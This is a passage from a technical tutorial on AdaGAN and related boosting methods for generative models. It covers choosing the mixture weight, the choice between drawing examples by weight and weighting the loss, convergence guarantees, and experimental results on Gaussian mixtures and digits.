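| 0.2 | 0.991 | 0.474 | 0.006 | 95% | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.547 | 0.500 | 0 | 100% | 2 |

λ barely changes as β falls from 1 to 0.2. If the new model reproduced its target perfectly, all these values of β would give almost the same combined model, with every kind at about 99% of its share in the data. The old model supplies only about a twentieth of the giraffes it should, which leaves a gap of about 19 percentage points. The new model can fill this gap by supplying half of all samples, with 39% of them giraffes, or a fifth of all samples, with 95% of them giraffes.

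At β = 0.1 the new model cannot close the gap. Even if it produces only giraffes, it adds just 10 percentage points to their share, so λ drops to 0.547 and giraffes stay at 55% of their proper share. The weights on cats and dogs reach zero when β falls to 0.19, and below about that value the new model is too small a part of the mixture to close the gap.

With the ten pictures and β = ½, the faulty stopping test leaves λ at 5.03, and the weights add up to 9.06. After rescaling, the giraffes' share is 22%, when it should be 39%.

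### Choosing β

Theorem 1 alone is not enough to choose β. A larger β never makes the best possible mixture worse, and at β = 1 the new model replaces the old one and its target is the original data. Tolstikhin and colleagues note that this would be the right choice if a GAN could match its target. But the first GAN was trained on that same target and didn't match it, which is why a new model is needed.

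What the new model needs is a training set in which the missing kind is common enough that it can't ignore it. How common it becomes depends on β in a simple way. Suppose that the model never produces a fraction δ of the data but is otherwise right. As long as β is at least δ, every missing example gets the maximum weight, 1/(Nβ), and together they make up δ/β of the next training run. Here are 50,000 photographs of which 1% are giraffes, all missing:

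| β | Giraffes' share of the next training run | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 49,500 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 27,500 |
| 0.05 | 20% | about 10,800 |
| 0.02 | 50% | about 1,980 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 500 |

With β = ½, giraffes make up 2% of the new model's training set. If the first model left them out when they were 1% of its data, the second may well do the same at 2%. With β = 0.01, the new model cannot leave them out, but it has only 500 pictures to learn from.

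With **equal shares (β = 1/t)**, the new model in round t gets a share of 1/t, so after ten rounds each of the ten models supplies a tenth. Tolstikhin and colleagues recommend this rule, which has nothing to tune. It gradually increases the weight on kinds that are still missing. If the giraffes are still missing in round ten, they make up 10% of that round's training set. The drawback is a slow start for rare kinds, as in the table's first row. The rule suits a first model that misses a large part of the data. In the AdaGAN experiments on artificial data with ten clusters, the first GAN typically covered only about 60% of the data, so a share of one half for the second model was reasonable.

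A constant β gives missing modes high training weights from the first round, but the older models' shares of the final samples shrink geometrically. With β = ½, the tenth model supplies half of the samples and the first supplies 0.2%, so one bad late round can spoil half of the output. With β = 0.2, the tenth model supplies only 20% and the first still supplies 13%.

In the AdaGAN preprint's tests with ten clusters and ten rounds, median coverage of the data was 100% for a constant β of 0.2, 99% for 0.3, 90% for 0.4 and 91% for 0.5. Equal shares (β = 1/t) reached 97%, but they reached 100% in another set of runs on the same problem, so differences of a few points mean little. The preprint says that the alternatives do worse than 1/t, which its results for 0.2 and 0.3 don't support. The published version says only that other rules made no significant difference, which is a fairer reading.

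**A fraction of examples to keep.** The trainer can instead decide how many examples should have a positive weight and work back to β. This controls directly how much of the data the new model sees, and the fraction can shrink from one round to the next as fewer kinds are missing. A formula gives the answer without any search. Sort the examples by ratio, largest first, and write S_k for the sum of 1/r over the first k. At most k examples keep a positive weight when

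β/(1 − β) ≤ (k/r_(k+1) − S_k)/N.

For the two giraffes among the ten pictures, the right-hand side is (2 × 1.222 − 0.105)/10 = 0.234, which gives β ≤ 0.19, as before. The largest allowed β is the sensible choice, since a smaller one keeps no more examples and closes less of the gap. When examples have the same ratio, it can be impossible to keep exactly a given fraction of them. For example, no β keeps exactly five of the ten pictures, because the eight cats and dogs all have the same ratio.

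Tolstikhin and colleagues also suggest fixing a threshold for the ratio and keeping the fraction of examples above it, because they take a high value to mark a region the model underproduces. But their ratio is q/p, which is high where the model overproduces. With 1/r, the trainer must therefore count the examples below the threshold.

Counting the examples with a positive weight can also be misleading. At β = 0.2 all ten pictures keep some weight, but the effective sample size is only 2.2. It therefore seems better to set a minimum effective sample size and choose β to meet it. If no weights are zero, the formula above can be solved for β. For a minimum of five out of ten pictures, (1 − β)/β = √(1/0.219) = 2.14, so β = 0.32. If some weights are zero, trying a few values of β is enough, since the effective sample size never falls as β rises.

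### What goes wrong when β is too small

As β approaches zero, n* concentrates on the single example with the highest ratio. Tolstikhin and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier method by Saharon Rosset and Eran Segal, which derived the best component to add with an infinitesimal share of the mixture. That component is a model that produces only one point, and a GAN is flexible enough to do this.

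Long before that limit, the new model has so few examples that it can memorise them. The combined model then produces copies of 500 giraffes. The next round may not reveal this, because the copied giraffes get low ratios and their weights fall as if the model had learned to draw giraffes. Held-out giraffes would still get high ratios, so the previous section's test for a memorising model works here too.

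The examples with the highest ratios may also not be worth learning. The model's output lacks corrupted files and photographs of printed pages just as it lacks giraffes, so the ratio is high for all of them. At β = ½ a few such pictures do little harm because none can have more than twice its ordinary weight, but at β = 0.01 each can have a hundred times its ordinary weight. It takes a few minutes to look at the fifty pictures with the largest weights before starting a training run that may last for days.

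A small β also magnifies the discriminator's errors on ordinary pictures. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Tolstikhin and colleagues asked how a suboptimal discriminator would affect the weights. They replied in the published paper that the weights emphasised at least some of the missing modes as long as the discriminator could reasonably tell covered examples from missing ones. That is probably right for a moderate β. An example's weight relative to ordinary training is (λ − (1 − β)/r)/β, so a 10% error in a ratio near 1 shifts the weight by about 0.1 at β = ½ and by about 0.9 at β = 0.1.

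In the ten-picture example, suppose noise gives four of the eight cats and dogs a score of 0.47 and the other four 0.43. At β = ½ their weights are 0.086 and 0.067, a harmless difference. At β = 0.2 the four with the higher score get 0.023 each and the other four get zero, so noise has removed four pictures from the training set.

The lower limit for β depends on δ, the fraction of the data that the model never produces. Theorem 1 implies that λ can't exceed β/δ, so if β is half of δ, even a perfect new model leaves every missing kind of example at no more than half its proper share. Tolstikhin and colleagues argue that β should exceed δ, since a model that misses a lot needs a large correction. Another referee objected that their guarantees then require the model and the data to overlap on at least 1 − β of the data, while in practice the two often don't overlap at all.

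The objection holds for raw pixels. If artifacts distinguish every generated picture from the real ones, δ is 1, and the theory implies discarding the old model. Pretrained features or added noise, the previous section's remedies for poor overlap, make δ meaningful. One minus the average of r over the model's samples then gives a rough estimate of δ.

A trainer could start from 1/t and check three numbers before training: the estimate of δ, the effective sample size, and the share of the weight that falls on the kinds known to be missing. If that share has hardly risen, β is too large and can be lowered until it reaches the limit set by δ or by the floor on the effective sample size. A floor of a few hundred examples may be enough for a mixture of Gaussians, but an image GAN trained from scratch usually needs many thousands. If the missing kind has too few examples to meet the floor at any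 useful β, reweighting will not make up for that, and collecting more examples of it is a better use of time.

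## Training the later rounds and what AdaGAN achieved

After computing the weights, AdaGAN trains a new model on the weighted data, adds it to the mixture, and repeats the process.

### The complete loop

The first round is ordinary GAN training. In each later round, the trainer fits a new discriminator to separate samples of the mixture so far from the original, *unweighted* training set, and turns its outputs into weights w_i. The trainer then trains a new GAN on mini-batches (small random groups of examples used at each step), drawing example i with probability w_i. The new generator joins the mixture with share β, and the trainer multiplies the earlier generators' shares by 1 − β. To produce a sample, the trainer picks a generator at random according to the shares and feeds it random numbers.

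It is easy to train the discriminator on the wrong data. In the running example, a perfect second model at β = ½ leaves dogs and giraffes both at 8/9 of their proper share, so the third model should treat them alike. If the trainer compares the mixture with the weighted data from round two, giraffes get a ratio of 1.72 and dogs 0.88, so the third model trains on too many giraffes. If the trainer compares the real data with the newest generator alone, cats look missing because that generator makes none, and the third model learns to make cats even though the first model already makes far too many.

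AdaGAN computes the weights afresh from the current mixture in each round, whereas AdaBoost, which inspired it, updates each example's previous weight. Bad weights can therefore spoil one model, but they don't carry over into the next set.

### The cost of T rounds

T rounds require training T GANs and T − 1 reweighting discriminators. The discriminators take little compute. On MNIST, Tolstikhin and colleagues trained each GAN for 200 epochs and each discriminator for 5. Training five discriminators per round, so that every example is scored by one that wasn't trained on it, would increase compute by only about a tenth.

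The rounds have to run one after another, because each needs samples from the models before it. Ten independent GANs can train at the same time on ten machines, so ten rounds of AdaGAN may take ten times as long for the same total compute. Sampling takes no more compute than with one GAN, since each sample uses one generator, but it requires storing all the generators.

The published algorithm takes the number of rounds, T, as an input and has no stopping rule, but the held-out loss of each round's discriminator can serve as one. With equal numbers of real and generated examples, a perfect discriminator's average logistic loss is log 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which was 0.693 − 0.096 = 0.597 for the first model in the running example. As the mixture approaches the data, the held-out loss should rise towards 0.693. If a round doesn't raise it, the new model has probably not helped.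 This check adds almost no computation, because the next round would need that discriminator anyway.

A less obvious drawback is the loss of a smooth latent space, the space of random inputs. In a single GAN, gradually changing one input into another gradually changes one picture into the other. In a mixture, the two pictures may come from different generators, with no path connecting them. This matters a lot to anyone who wants to interpolate between images or edit them by adjusting the input. Tolstikhin and colleagues see a possible benefit because the choice of generator becomes a discrete input, which might come to represent something like the object's class.

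### Drawing by weight or weighting the loss

AdaGAN draws each real example with probability w_i. A trainer could instead draw the examples uniformly and multiply each one's loss by N·w_i, which is easier in many code bases. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) points out that the two methods have the same average gradient but different gradient noise.

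In the example of 50,000 photographs, 1% are giraffes, all missed so far, and β = 0.02, so giraffes should make up half of the training signal. Drawing examples by weight puts about 32 giraffes into each batch of 64. With a weighted loss, about half of all batches contain no giraffe, and each giraffe that does appear has a weight of 50. If all examples have gradients of similar size, the mean squared gradient is about 25 times larger with the weighted loss than with drawing by weight. This factor is N divided by the effective sample size, 50,000/1,980. At β = ½ the factor is 1.01, so the choice between the two methods hardly matters.

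An and colleagues also show that the noise can push training away from the right answer. In their one-parameter problem, the loss has two minima, and the deeper one belongs to a group that makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample. Training stays near a minimum if a certain stability number is at most 1. At a learning rate of 0.5, that number for the deeper minimum is 0.55 when examples are drawn by weight and 1.30 when the loss is weighted. The run with the weighted loss drifted to the shallower minimum. Training a GAN is a very different problem, but it is already easily destabilized, so extra noise is unlikely to help.

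#### Weights that stop mattering

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, raised a different worry about loss weights. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights shifted the predictions as expected early in training, but the shift had gone after 1,000 epochs. The 17 differently weighted models agreed on 82% of test labels on average, about the same as the 78% agreement between models that differed only in their random starting point. The pattern also held for the language model BERT, but it took over 100 epochs to settle, and people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

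Weighting the training examples can have little lasting effect on a large network because the network can classify every example correctly, so it never has to trade one against another. With the usual loss, an example with weight w that is classified correctly by a margin m contributes roughly w·e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − log w)). A weight of 256 therefore acts like a reduction of about 5.5 in the margin, which matters less and less as the margins grow during training. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, a linear classifier converges to the same boundary for any bounded weights, and the weights affect only the speed of convergence. Where the classes overlap, the weights do determine the solution.

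Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large network parameters restored some of the effect of importance weights, as did batch normalisation (rescaling the activations within each batch), while dropout (randomly switching off units) did not. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) replaces the standard loss with one that falls off as a power of the margin. An importance weight then rescales the margin instead of shifting it, so its influence doesn't fade. The new loss performed better than the standard one on imbalanced image data.

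Byrd and Lipton also found that deleting part of a class from the training set changed the predictions permanently. Deletion removes points that constrain the decision boundary. AdaGAN instead draws some examples more often, which leaves every point in place, so by the same theory the effect of its sampling should fade too, except for examples whose weight is zero.

#### Generative models

Unlike a classifier, a generative model is trained to reproduce frequencies. For flow models, *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (2025) proves that multiplying each example's loss by w(x) makes the model learn a density proportional to w(x)p(x). The weights affect what the model learns because many pictures can lead to the same noisy intermediate image, and the best prediction from that image is their weighted average. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models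 From Biased Dataset* (2024) describes the same approach for diffusion models, with an estimated density ratio as the weight.

GANs are a less clear case because the weights affect the generator only through the discriminator, which is a classifier. If the discriminator completely separates real from generated examples, the argument about growing margins applies to it. But the generator keeps changing, so the discriminator never settles, and only experiments can show how much effect the weights still have.

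Diesendruck, Elenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Importance Weighted Generative Networks*, trained small GANs on synthetic data skewed in a known way, so that the correct weights were exact. They compared loss weights with copying each example in proportion to its weight (rounded up to a whole number), which is close to drawing by weight. The entries are KL divergences between the generated samples and the target, averaged over 20 runs:

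| Method | 2 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weights | 0.18 | 0.49 | 2.79 |
| Loss weights, rescaled to a fixed total | 0.09 | 0.39 | 2.31 |
| Copied examples | 0.15 | 0.34 | 1.41 |

Copying gave half the divergence of plain loss weights in ten dimensions. Rescaling the weights so they always add up to the same total was the best of the three methods in two dimensions, and it is a simple improvement for anyone who has to use a weighted loss.

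The gap can be much wider on images. In *Leverage Score Sampling for Complete Mode Coverage in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Schreurs, Fanuel and colleagues (2021) reduced MNIST to the digits 0, 1 and 2, and made 2s a twentieth as common as each of the others. They counted the 2s among 10,000 generated digits. A model that matched the data would produce about 240, and a balanced model would produce about 3,333.

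| Method | Number of 2s |
|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 129 |
| Plain GAN with exact loss weights | 147 |
| BuresGAN | 142 |
| BuresGAN, drawing by weight | 1,461 or 1,566 |

A loss weight of 20 on the 2s did almost nothing. BuresGAN adds a term to the generator's loss that compares the spread of real and generated features. The sampling weights were leverage scores, which measure how unusual an example's features are, rather than density ratios, and the two results in the last row come from two ways of computing those features. So the table doesn't compare the same weights applied through sampling and through the loss, which is the experiment a trainer would most like to see. Loss weights can help, though. On a ring of eight Gaussians, four of them rare, the plain GAN covered 5.0 on average and the GAN with loss weights covered all 8. Diesendruck and colleagues also report rebalancing three MNIST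 digits accurately with weighted losses.

Drawing training examples by weight is the better default for AdaGAN. It is less noisy when β is small, has done better in most existing comparisons, and requires no changes to the GAN's code.

### What the theory guarantees

The simplest guarantee is that if the new model reproduces its target exactly, the f-divergence between the data and the mixture falls to at most 1 − β times its previous value. This follows from the convexity of f-divergences. If the new model reproduced the original data instead, the mixture would be (1 − β)q + βp, and its divergence from p would be at most 1 − β times that of q, since the divergence of p from itself is zero. The ideal target n* does at least as well, so the bound holds for it too.

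It follows that the bound gives no credit to the reweighting, since a perfect copy of the unweighted data would satisfy it too. The running example shows how loose it is. Here the new models are perfect and β = 1/t:

| Round | β | New model's target (dogs / giraffes / cats) | Mixture after the round | KL(p‖m) | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 50% / 10% / 40% | 0.416 | – |
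| 2 | 1/2 | 39% / 61% / 0% | 44% / 36% / 20% | 0.037 | 0.208 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 56% / 44% / 0% | 48% / 39% / 13% | 0.005 | 0.139 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 56% / 44% / 0% | 50% / 40% / 10% | 0 | 0.104 |

Under the 1/t rule, the limits multiply, so the divergence after T models is at most 1/T of the first model's. For ten models, that guarantees only a tenfold reduction. With a constant β of ½, the guaranteed reduction after adding nine models is 512-fold, and with β = 0.2 it is about sevenfold. A sharper bound that also uses λ and the largest remaining surplus gives 0.041 for round 2, close to the true value of 0.037.

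#### Exact convergence

In the table, the mixture matches the data exactly after round 4. The first model produces cats at four times their rate in the data, but by then it makes up only a quarter of the mixture, which cancels the excess.

The general condition is the same. With perfect models and a constant β, the mixture reaches the data in finitely many rounds exactly when there is some finite factor R by which the first model overproduces anything at most, so that r never falls below 1/R. The number of models to add is the smallest k with (1 − β)^k · R ≤ 1. For R = 4 that means two models at β = ½ and seven at β = 0.2. (The formula in the paper by Tolstikhin and colleagues comes out one short, because it leaves out the last addition.)

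If the first model generates images that never occur in the data, R is infinite, and the mixture approaches the data distribution without ever reaching it. This applies to any image GAN with visible artifacts. The later GANs will have artifacts too, so exact convergence is more a check on the theory than a result to expect in training.

#### Imperfect models

Tolstikhin and colleagues give two conditions under which adding a GAN to the mixture still helps, even though it does not match its target exactly. Here γ is the new model's divergence from its target divided by the current mixture's divergence from the data.

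The condition for the target that AdaGAN uses is γ < β/4. It covers divergences whose square root obeys the triangle inequality, including Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger. The mixture's divergence is then at most

(√(γβ) + √(1 − β))²

times its old value. With β = ½ and γ = 0.05, this comes to 0.75, a guaranteed improvement of a quarter. With β = 0.1 and the same γ, it comes to 1.04, which guarantees nothing.

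Expanding the square shows why improvement is harder when β is small. The new model's benefit is about β, and the damage from its errors is about 2√(γβ). When β falls by a factor of 100, the benefit falls by the same factor, but the damage falls only by a factor of 10. The benefit exceeds the damage only if γ is below about β/4.

This condition is hard to meet. In the running example, the first GAN's Jensen–Shannon divergence from its target was 0.096. At β = ½ the second GAN's divergence must be at most 0.012, about an eighth as large, although it has the same architecture and a more lopsided training set. By round ten β is 0.1, and the new GAN's divergence from its target can be at most a fortieth of a divergence that the earlier rounds have already made small. Tolstikhin and colleagues concede that the condition is perhaps too strong to be called "weak learnability", a name they borrow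 from AdaBoost.

The other condition is much milder, but it applies only to the second target, which scales up the old model's part instead of scaling down the data. If β exceeds the share of the data that the current mixture never produces, any γ below 1 reduces the divergence to at most 1 − β(1 − γ) times its old value. With γ = 0.5, that factor is 0.75 at β = 0.5 and 0.95 at β = 0.1. If the mixture still misses all the giraffes, which make up 40% of the data, β has to be above 0.4. Under the 1/t rule, β is below 0.4 from the third round on, so the second model has to learn most of what the first one missed.

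Both conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so a GAN that violates them may still improve the mixture.

### Results on Gaussian mixtures

Tolstikhin and colleagues tested AdaGAN on points in the plane, drawn from mixtures of 1 to 10 well-separated Gaussians. The networks were tiny, with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units in the generator and 20 and 10 in the discriminator. They trained on 64,000 points for 15 epochs. The researchers ran each setting 35 times.

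The main score is coverage. It takes the region where the model's density is highest and which holds 95% of the model's samples, and counts the share of the real data inside that region. A GAN that finds six of ten equally common clusters scores about 0.6. These are the medians:

| Method | 1 mode | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GAN | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
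| Best of ten GANs | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Ten independent GANs, mixed equally | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| AdaGAN, three rounds | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| AdaGAN, ten rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fair comparison for AdaGAN is a mixture of ten independent GANs, which uses the same compute. At ten modes, that mixture provides most of the gain over a single GAN, from 0.59 to 0.89, and the reweighting provides the rest. AdaGAN was also more reliable. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs at ten modes was 0.2 to 0.7 for one GAN and 0.7 to 1.0 for the independent mixture, while both ends rounded to 1.0 for AdaGAN. Those AdaGAN runs were somewhat lucky, since its 5th percentile was only 0.8 in the other set of runs, which had the median of 0.97 mentioned in the previous section.

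A model can get a high coverage score without matching the data closely. An exact match would score 0.95, so a score of 1.00 implies that the model spreads beyond the data. Coverage is also a poor measure of proportions. If the three kinds of picture in the running example were round clusters of equal width, the first model would score 0.91 despite making only a quarter of the giraffes it should.

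The paper therefore also reports the average log-likelihood of the real data, which drops sharply when a model misses modes (higher is better). At ten modes the median was −55.5 for one GAN, −6.1 for ten independent GANs and −5.9 for AdaGAN. The last two are nearly equal, as are their 5th percentiles, −6.3 and −6.2. At seven modes AdaGAN had a clearer lead, −5.0 against −5.8.

AdaGAN with ordinary GANs also did significantly better than an unrolled GAN given the same compute. In an unrolled GAN, the generator takes account of the discriminator's next few updates, and training with five such steps takes about as much compute as three rounds of AdaGAN. Using unrolled GANs instead of ordinary ones inside AdaGAN made no significant difference.

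### Keeping the top fraction of examples

In 2016, Yaxing Wang and colleagues had proposed the cruder rule of training the next GAN only on the fraction of real examples with the highest discriminator scores. This rule doesn't require computing λ, and the effective sample size is the number of examples kept.

The proportions are wrong, though. In the running example, the top half of the data consists of all the giraffes and a fifth of the dogs. With β = ½, a perfect model of that half gives a KL(p‖m) of 0.062, compared with 0.037 when weighting by n* and 0.096 without reweighting.

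Tolstikhin and colleagues write that the rule "often fails to address the missing modes problem". Yet in their main results, keeping the top half reached a median coverage of 1.00 at ten modes after ten rounds, the same as AdaGAN. Their appendix resolves the conflict. It varies the fraction and also tries two discriminators, one that has seen only the last generator's samples, as in the original rule, and one that has seen samples from the whole mixture:

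| Fraction kept | Last generator only | Whole mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The rule fails when it both keeps few examples and uses a discriminator that compares the real data with only the newest generator. In that case ten GANs did no better than one, probably because later rounds kept returning to the same clusters. After a GAN learns one cluster, the other nine look equally missing, including those that earlier GANs covered. Keeping half the data hides the problem, because ten different halves together will probably include every cluster.

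When the discriminator is trained against the whole mixture, the crude rule works about as well as AdaGAN's exact weights. According to the appendix, it does worse than the 1/t version of AdaGAN, but the numbers there don't support this. Keeping only the top 10% gave a better log-likelihood at ten modes (−4.6 against −6.0), though it started slowly, with a coverage of 0.60 after three rounds against AdaGAN's 0.89. This suggests that comparing the data with the whole mixture matters more than getting the weights exactly right.

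All of these tests use clean clusters in two dimensions, where the discriminator's task is easy. AdaGAN missed a rare class in a later test, which the next section covers.

### Results on digits

The tests on images were inconclusive. Tolstikhin and colleagues ran AdaGAN for 5 and 10 rounds on MNIST and on a version with three digits side by side, which has 1,000 possible numbers. They wanted to use a pretrained digit classifier to count how many numbers each model could produce. But a simple GAN already produced all 1,000, so there were no missing numbers for AdaGAN to add.

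They then weakened the generators to reproduce the problem of missing modes, as earlier researchers had done. But the digits became so poor that the classifier labelled them more or less at random, and random labels also cover all 1,000 numbers. They decided against counting only the digits that the classifier was confident about, because that would have required an arbitrary threshold.

They could still look at the weights. In one run the first GAN generated thick digits, and the reweighting gave the thick digits in the data small weights and the thin ones large weights. After the second round the mixture generated both. Other rounds picked out vertical or slanted strokes. The discriminator was evidently finding real gaps in style, which a count of digit classes would have missed. Nobody had labelled the strokes, so there was no way to measure the improvement.

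## Other weighting rules for later rounds

AdaGAN's cap on the weights limits the harm from a wrong ratio, but it also makes rare kinds of pictures gain weight slowly. Two other methods use different rules. One weights examples by a power of the density ratio and multiplies the models together. The other doubles an example's weight only if the latest model doesn't cover it well enough.

### Weighting by a power of the ratio

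Grover and Ermon (2018), in *Boosted Generative Models*, aim the next model at a distribution proportional to r^τ, where the power τ lies between 0 and 1. (They write β for the power, which here means the mixture weight.) At τ = 0 the data stay unweighted, and at τ = 1 the weight is r itself. In the example with ten pictures, r is 0.82 for each of the eight cats and dogs and 19 for each of the two giraffes:

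| Power τ | Weight of each giraffe | Weight of each other picture | Giraffes' share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 20% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.177 | 0.081 | 35% | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.273 | 0.057 | 55% | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.018 | 85% | 2.7 |

AdaGAN at β = ½ gave the giraffes 39%, so it behaves here like a power of about 0.3.

The rules differ in how much one wrong ratio affects the weights. Suppose the discriminator gives one of the giraffes D = 0.999, which makes its ratio 999. That picture then makes up 98% of the next training run at τ = 1, and 73% at τ = ½. Under AdaGAN's rule, its weight only rises from 0.194 to 0.198.

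Grover and Ermon also combine the models differently. With h for the new model's density, the combined density is

q_new(x) = q(x) h(x)^α / Z,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the new model counts, and Z is the constant that makes the result add up to one. A product can correct surpluses, which a mixture can't. AdaGAN's second model can only avoid making more cats, but a factor that is small on cats removes the surplus directly. Products have the opposite blind spot. If q is zero on giraffes, no finite factor will bring them back.

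If the new model fits its target perfectly and α = 1, the product is proportional to p^τ q^(1−τ), a weighted geometric average of data and model. Replacing q with this product multiplies KL(p‖q) by at most 1 − τ. In the example with three kinds of picture, τ = ½ gives 56% dogs, 22% giraffes and 22% cats, and the divergence falls from 0.416 to 0.103, below the guaranteed limit of 0.208. At τ = 1 the product equals the data distribution. Grover and Ermon still recommend smaller powers when the target is hard to learn, although this slows progress.

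They treat every training example as equally probable, so an example's weight is proportional to 1/q(x)^τ. They get q(x) from the old model instead of estimating the ratio with a discriminator. This requires a model that can at least approximate the probability of an example, such as a Gaussian mixture or a variational autoencoder, so it doesn't work for GANs.

If the discriminator's r replaces 1/q as the weight, the new model learns the density p(x)r(x), because the training examples already follow p. Multiplying by q then gives p² instead of p. In the three-kinds example, the product would make 60% dogs, 38% giraffes and 2% cats. With ten separate pictures that each have probability 1/10, r and 1/q are proportional and the problem disappears. *Extrapolating Jet Radiation with Autoregressive Transformers* (2024), a particle physics paper, uses the density p(x)r(x) on purpose, to exaggerate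 the difference between data and model. It also warns that one form of its loss has a maximum where the model matches the data, so training would drive the model away from that match.

Someone who has only GANs can still use power weights in a mixture. With β = ½ and perfect new models, KL(p‖m) is 0.096 without reweighting, 0.056 when drawing examples in proportion to r, 0.049 when drawing them in proportion to √r, and 0.037 with AdaGAN's target. So the power rule gets most of the benefit of AdaGAN's target without computing λ, as long as the largest ratios are accurate.

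### The discriminator as a member of the ensemble

Grover and Ermon's other method trains no second generative model. It multiplies the old model by the discriminator's own estimate of the ratio:

q_new(x) = q(x) r̂(x)^α / Z.

The discriminator can use the loss for any f-divergence, with the matching formula to convert its output to r̂. Omitting the correction for unequal numbers of real and generated examples, or any other error that multiplies r̂ by a constant, doesn't affect the weights because normalizing by Z cancels the constant.

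In the ten-picture example, the old model makes giraffes 1% of the time, a nineteenth of their 20% share in the data. With α = 1, the factors 19 and 0.82 restore the 20% exactly, but with α = ½ giraffes reach only 5%.

A perfect discriminator would therefore finish the job in one step, and the reason for a smaller α is that real ones are imperfect. The reduction in KL(p‖q) is

α E_p[log r̂] − log E_q[r̂^α].

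At α = 1, this is the quantity used to compare discriminators in the section on checking them. There, the overconfident discriminator made the model worse by giving giraffes a ratio of 99 instead of 4. Setting α = 0.30 corrects this, since 99^0.30 is about 4. So α plays the same role as the slope in Platt scaling, and a trainer can find it by trying values on held-out examples, without training anything new.

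Grover and Ermon mostly set α by simple rules instead. They tried α = 1 for every model, an equal share for every model, and 1/2^t for the model from round t. The halving rule was the most stable as rounds were added. Equal shares made the discriminator version worse with each extra round.

#### The test on four Gaussians

Their clearest comparison uses 1,000 points in the plane from an equal mixture of four Gaussians. The base model is a mixture of only two Gaussians, so it cannot fit the data. Each boosting method then ran for two rounds, and the whole test ran ten times. The score is the negative log-likelihood of fresh data, where lower is better:

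| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.69 | 0.01 |
| Mixture, by an older additive method | 4.64 | 0.02 |
| Product of reweighted models (τ = 1) | 4.58 | 0.10 |
| Discriminators, cross-entropy loss | 4.42 | 0.01 |
| Discriminators, squared Hellinger loss | 4.35 | 0.01 |

If the four clusters hardly overlap, a perfect model would score about 4.22, so the best method closed roughly 70% of the gap to that score. The discriminators clearly beat the rest. The reweighted product's lead of 0.06 over the mixture is smaller than its standard error, so the difference between them is not clear. The mixture extends the older method of Rosset and Segal and is not AdaGAN.

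Discriminators also gave the best likelihood on all six binary datasets tested, which had 111 to 1,556 variables, with both kinds of base model. With a simple mixture as the base model, the negative log-likelihood on a set of accident records was 42.23 for the base, 43.19 for the additive method, 41.43 for reweighting and 34.51 with one discriminator. Evidently, it was easier to train a classifier to describe the old model's errors than to fit a new generative model to a reweighted dataset.

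#### Normalising and sampling

It is hard to draw samples from a product, because one can't just pick a model and run it, as with a mixture. Z is also hard to compute, because it is an integral over all possible pictures. For the binary datasets, Grover and Ermon estimated Z from a million samples. To draw handwritten digits, they ran a separate Markov chain (a long random walk that accepts or rejects small changes) for each picture and discarded the first 100,000 steps. They used only one discriminator per dataset in the binary tests, because a second round would have needed samples from the first product.

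Newer work has made products cheaper for diffusion models. A diffusion model learns a score, the gradient of its log-density at each noise level, and the gradient of the log of a product is just the sum of the scores. Following the summed scores looks like an easy way to sample, but it generally ends at the wrong distribution, because adding noise to a product is not the same as multiplying two noisy distributions. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, fix this by generating a batch of samples together and giving each one a running weight. For a geometric average with power a on one model and 1 − a on the other, the log-weight changes at each moment by

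½σ² a(a − 1) ‖s₁ − s₂‖²,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores and σ is the noise level. For a between 0 and 1 this is negative, so samples lose weight where the two models disagree. The method then resamples the batch according to the weights.

For the usual kind of diffusion model, the weights need almost no extra computation, and similar formulas cover plain products. Skreta and colleagues tested the method on molecules and text-to-image guidance, but not on boosting. A discriminator trained only on clean images would not fit this scheme, because the sampler needs a score at every noise level.

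### Convergence of boosting with discriminators

Grover and Ermon proved that a good enough factor improves the model, but gave no rate. Cranko and Nock (2019) gave one for the same product of discriminators in *Boosted Density Estimation Remastered*. They assume that the absolute value of the estimated log-ratio c(x) = log r̂(x) never exceeds some bound c\*. They also assume that, in every round, c/c\* averages at least γ_P > 0 over real examples and −c/c\* averages at least γ_Q > 0 over the current model's samples. This means the classifier must favor the correct class on average, by some minimum amount, for both real and generated examples.

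Under these assumptions and with step sizes α chosen to match, KL(p‖q) falls from its starting value K₀ to a target ϱ within

2(K₀ − ϱ)/(γ_P γ_Q)

rounds. In the three-kinds example a perfect discriminator has c = log 4 for giraffes, 0 for dogs and −log 4 for cats, so γ_P and γ_Q are both 0.3. Going from 0.416 to 0.1 would take at most 2 × 0.316/0.09 ≈ 7 rounds if later classifiers did equally well. Since one round with α = 1 is enough here, the bound is loose.

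A second theorem gives geometric convergence, in which every round removes at least a fixed fraction of what is left. It needs one more condition, that the classifier not underestimate log r too badly on average over the real data. The divergence after T rounds is then at most

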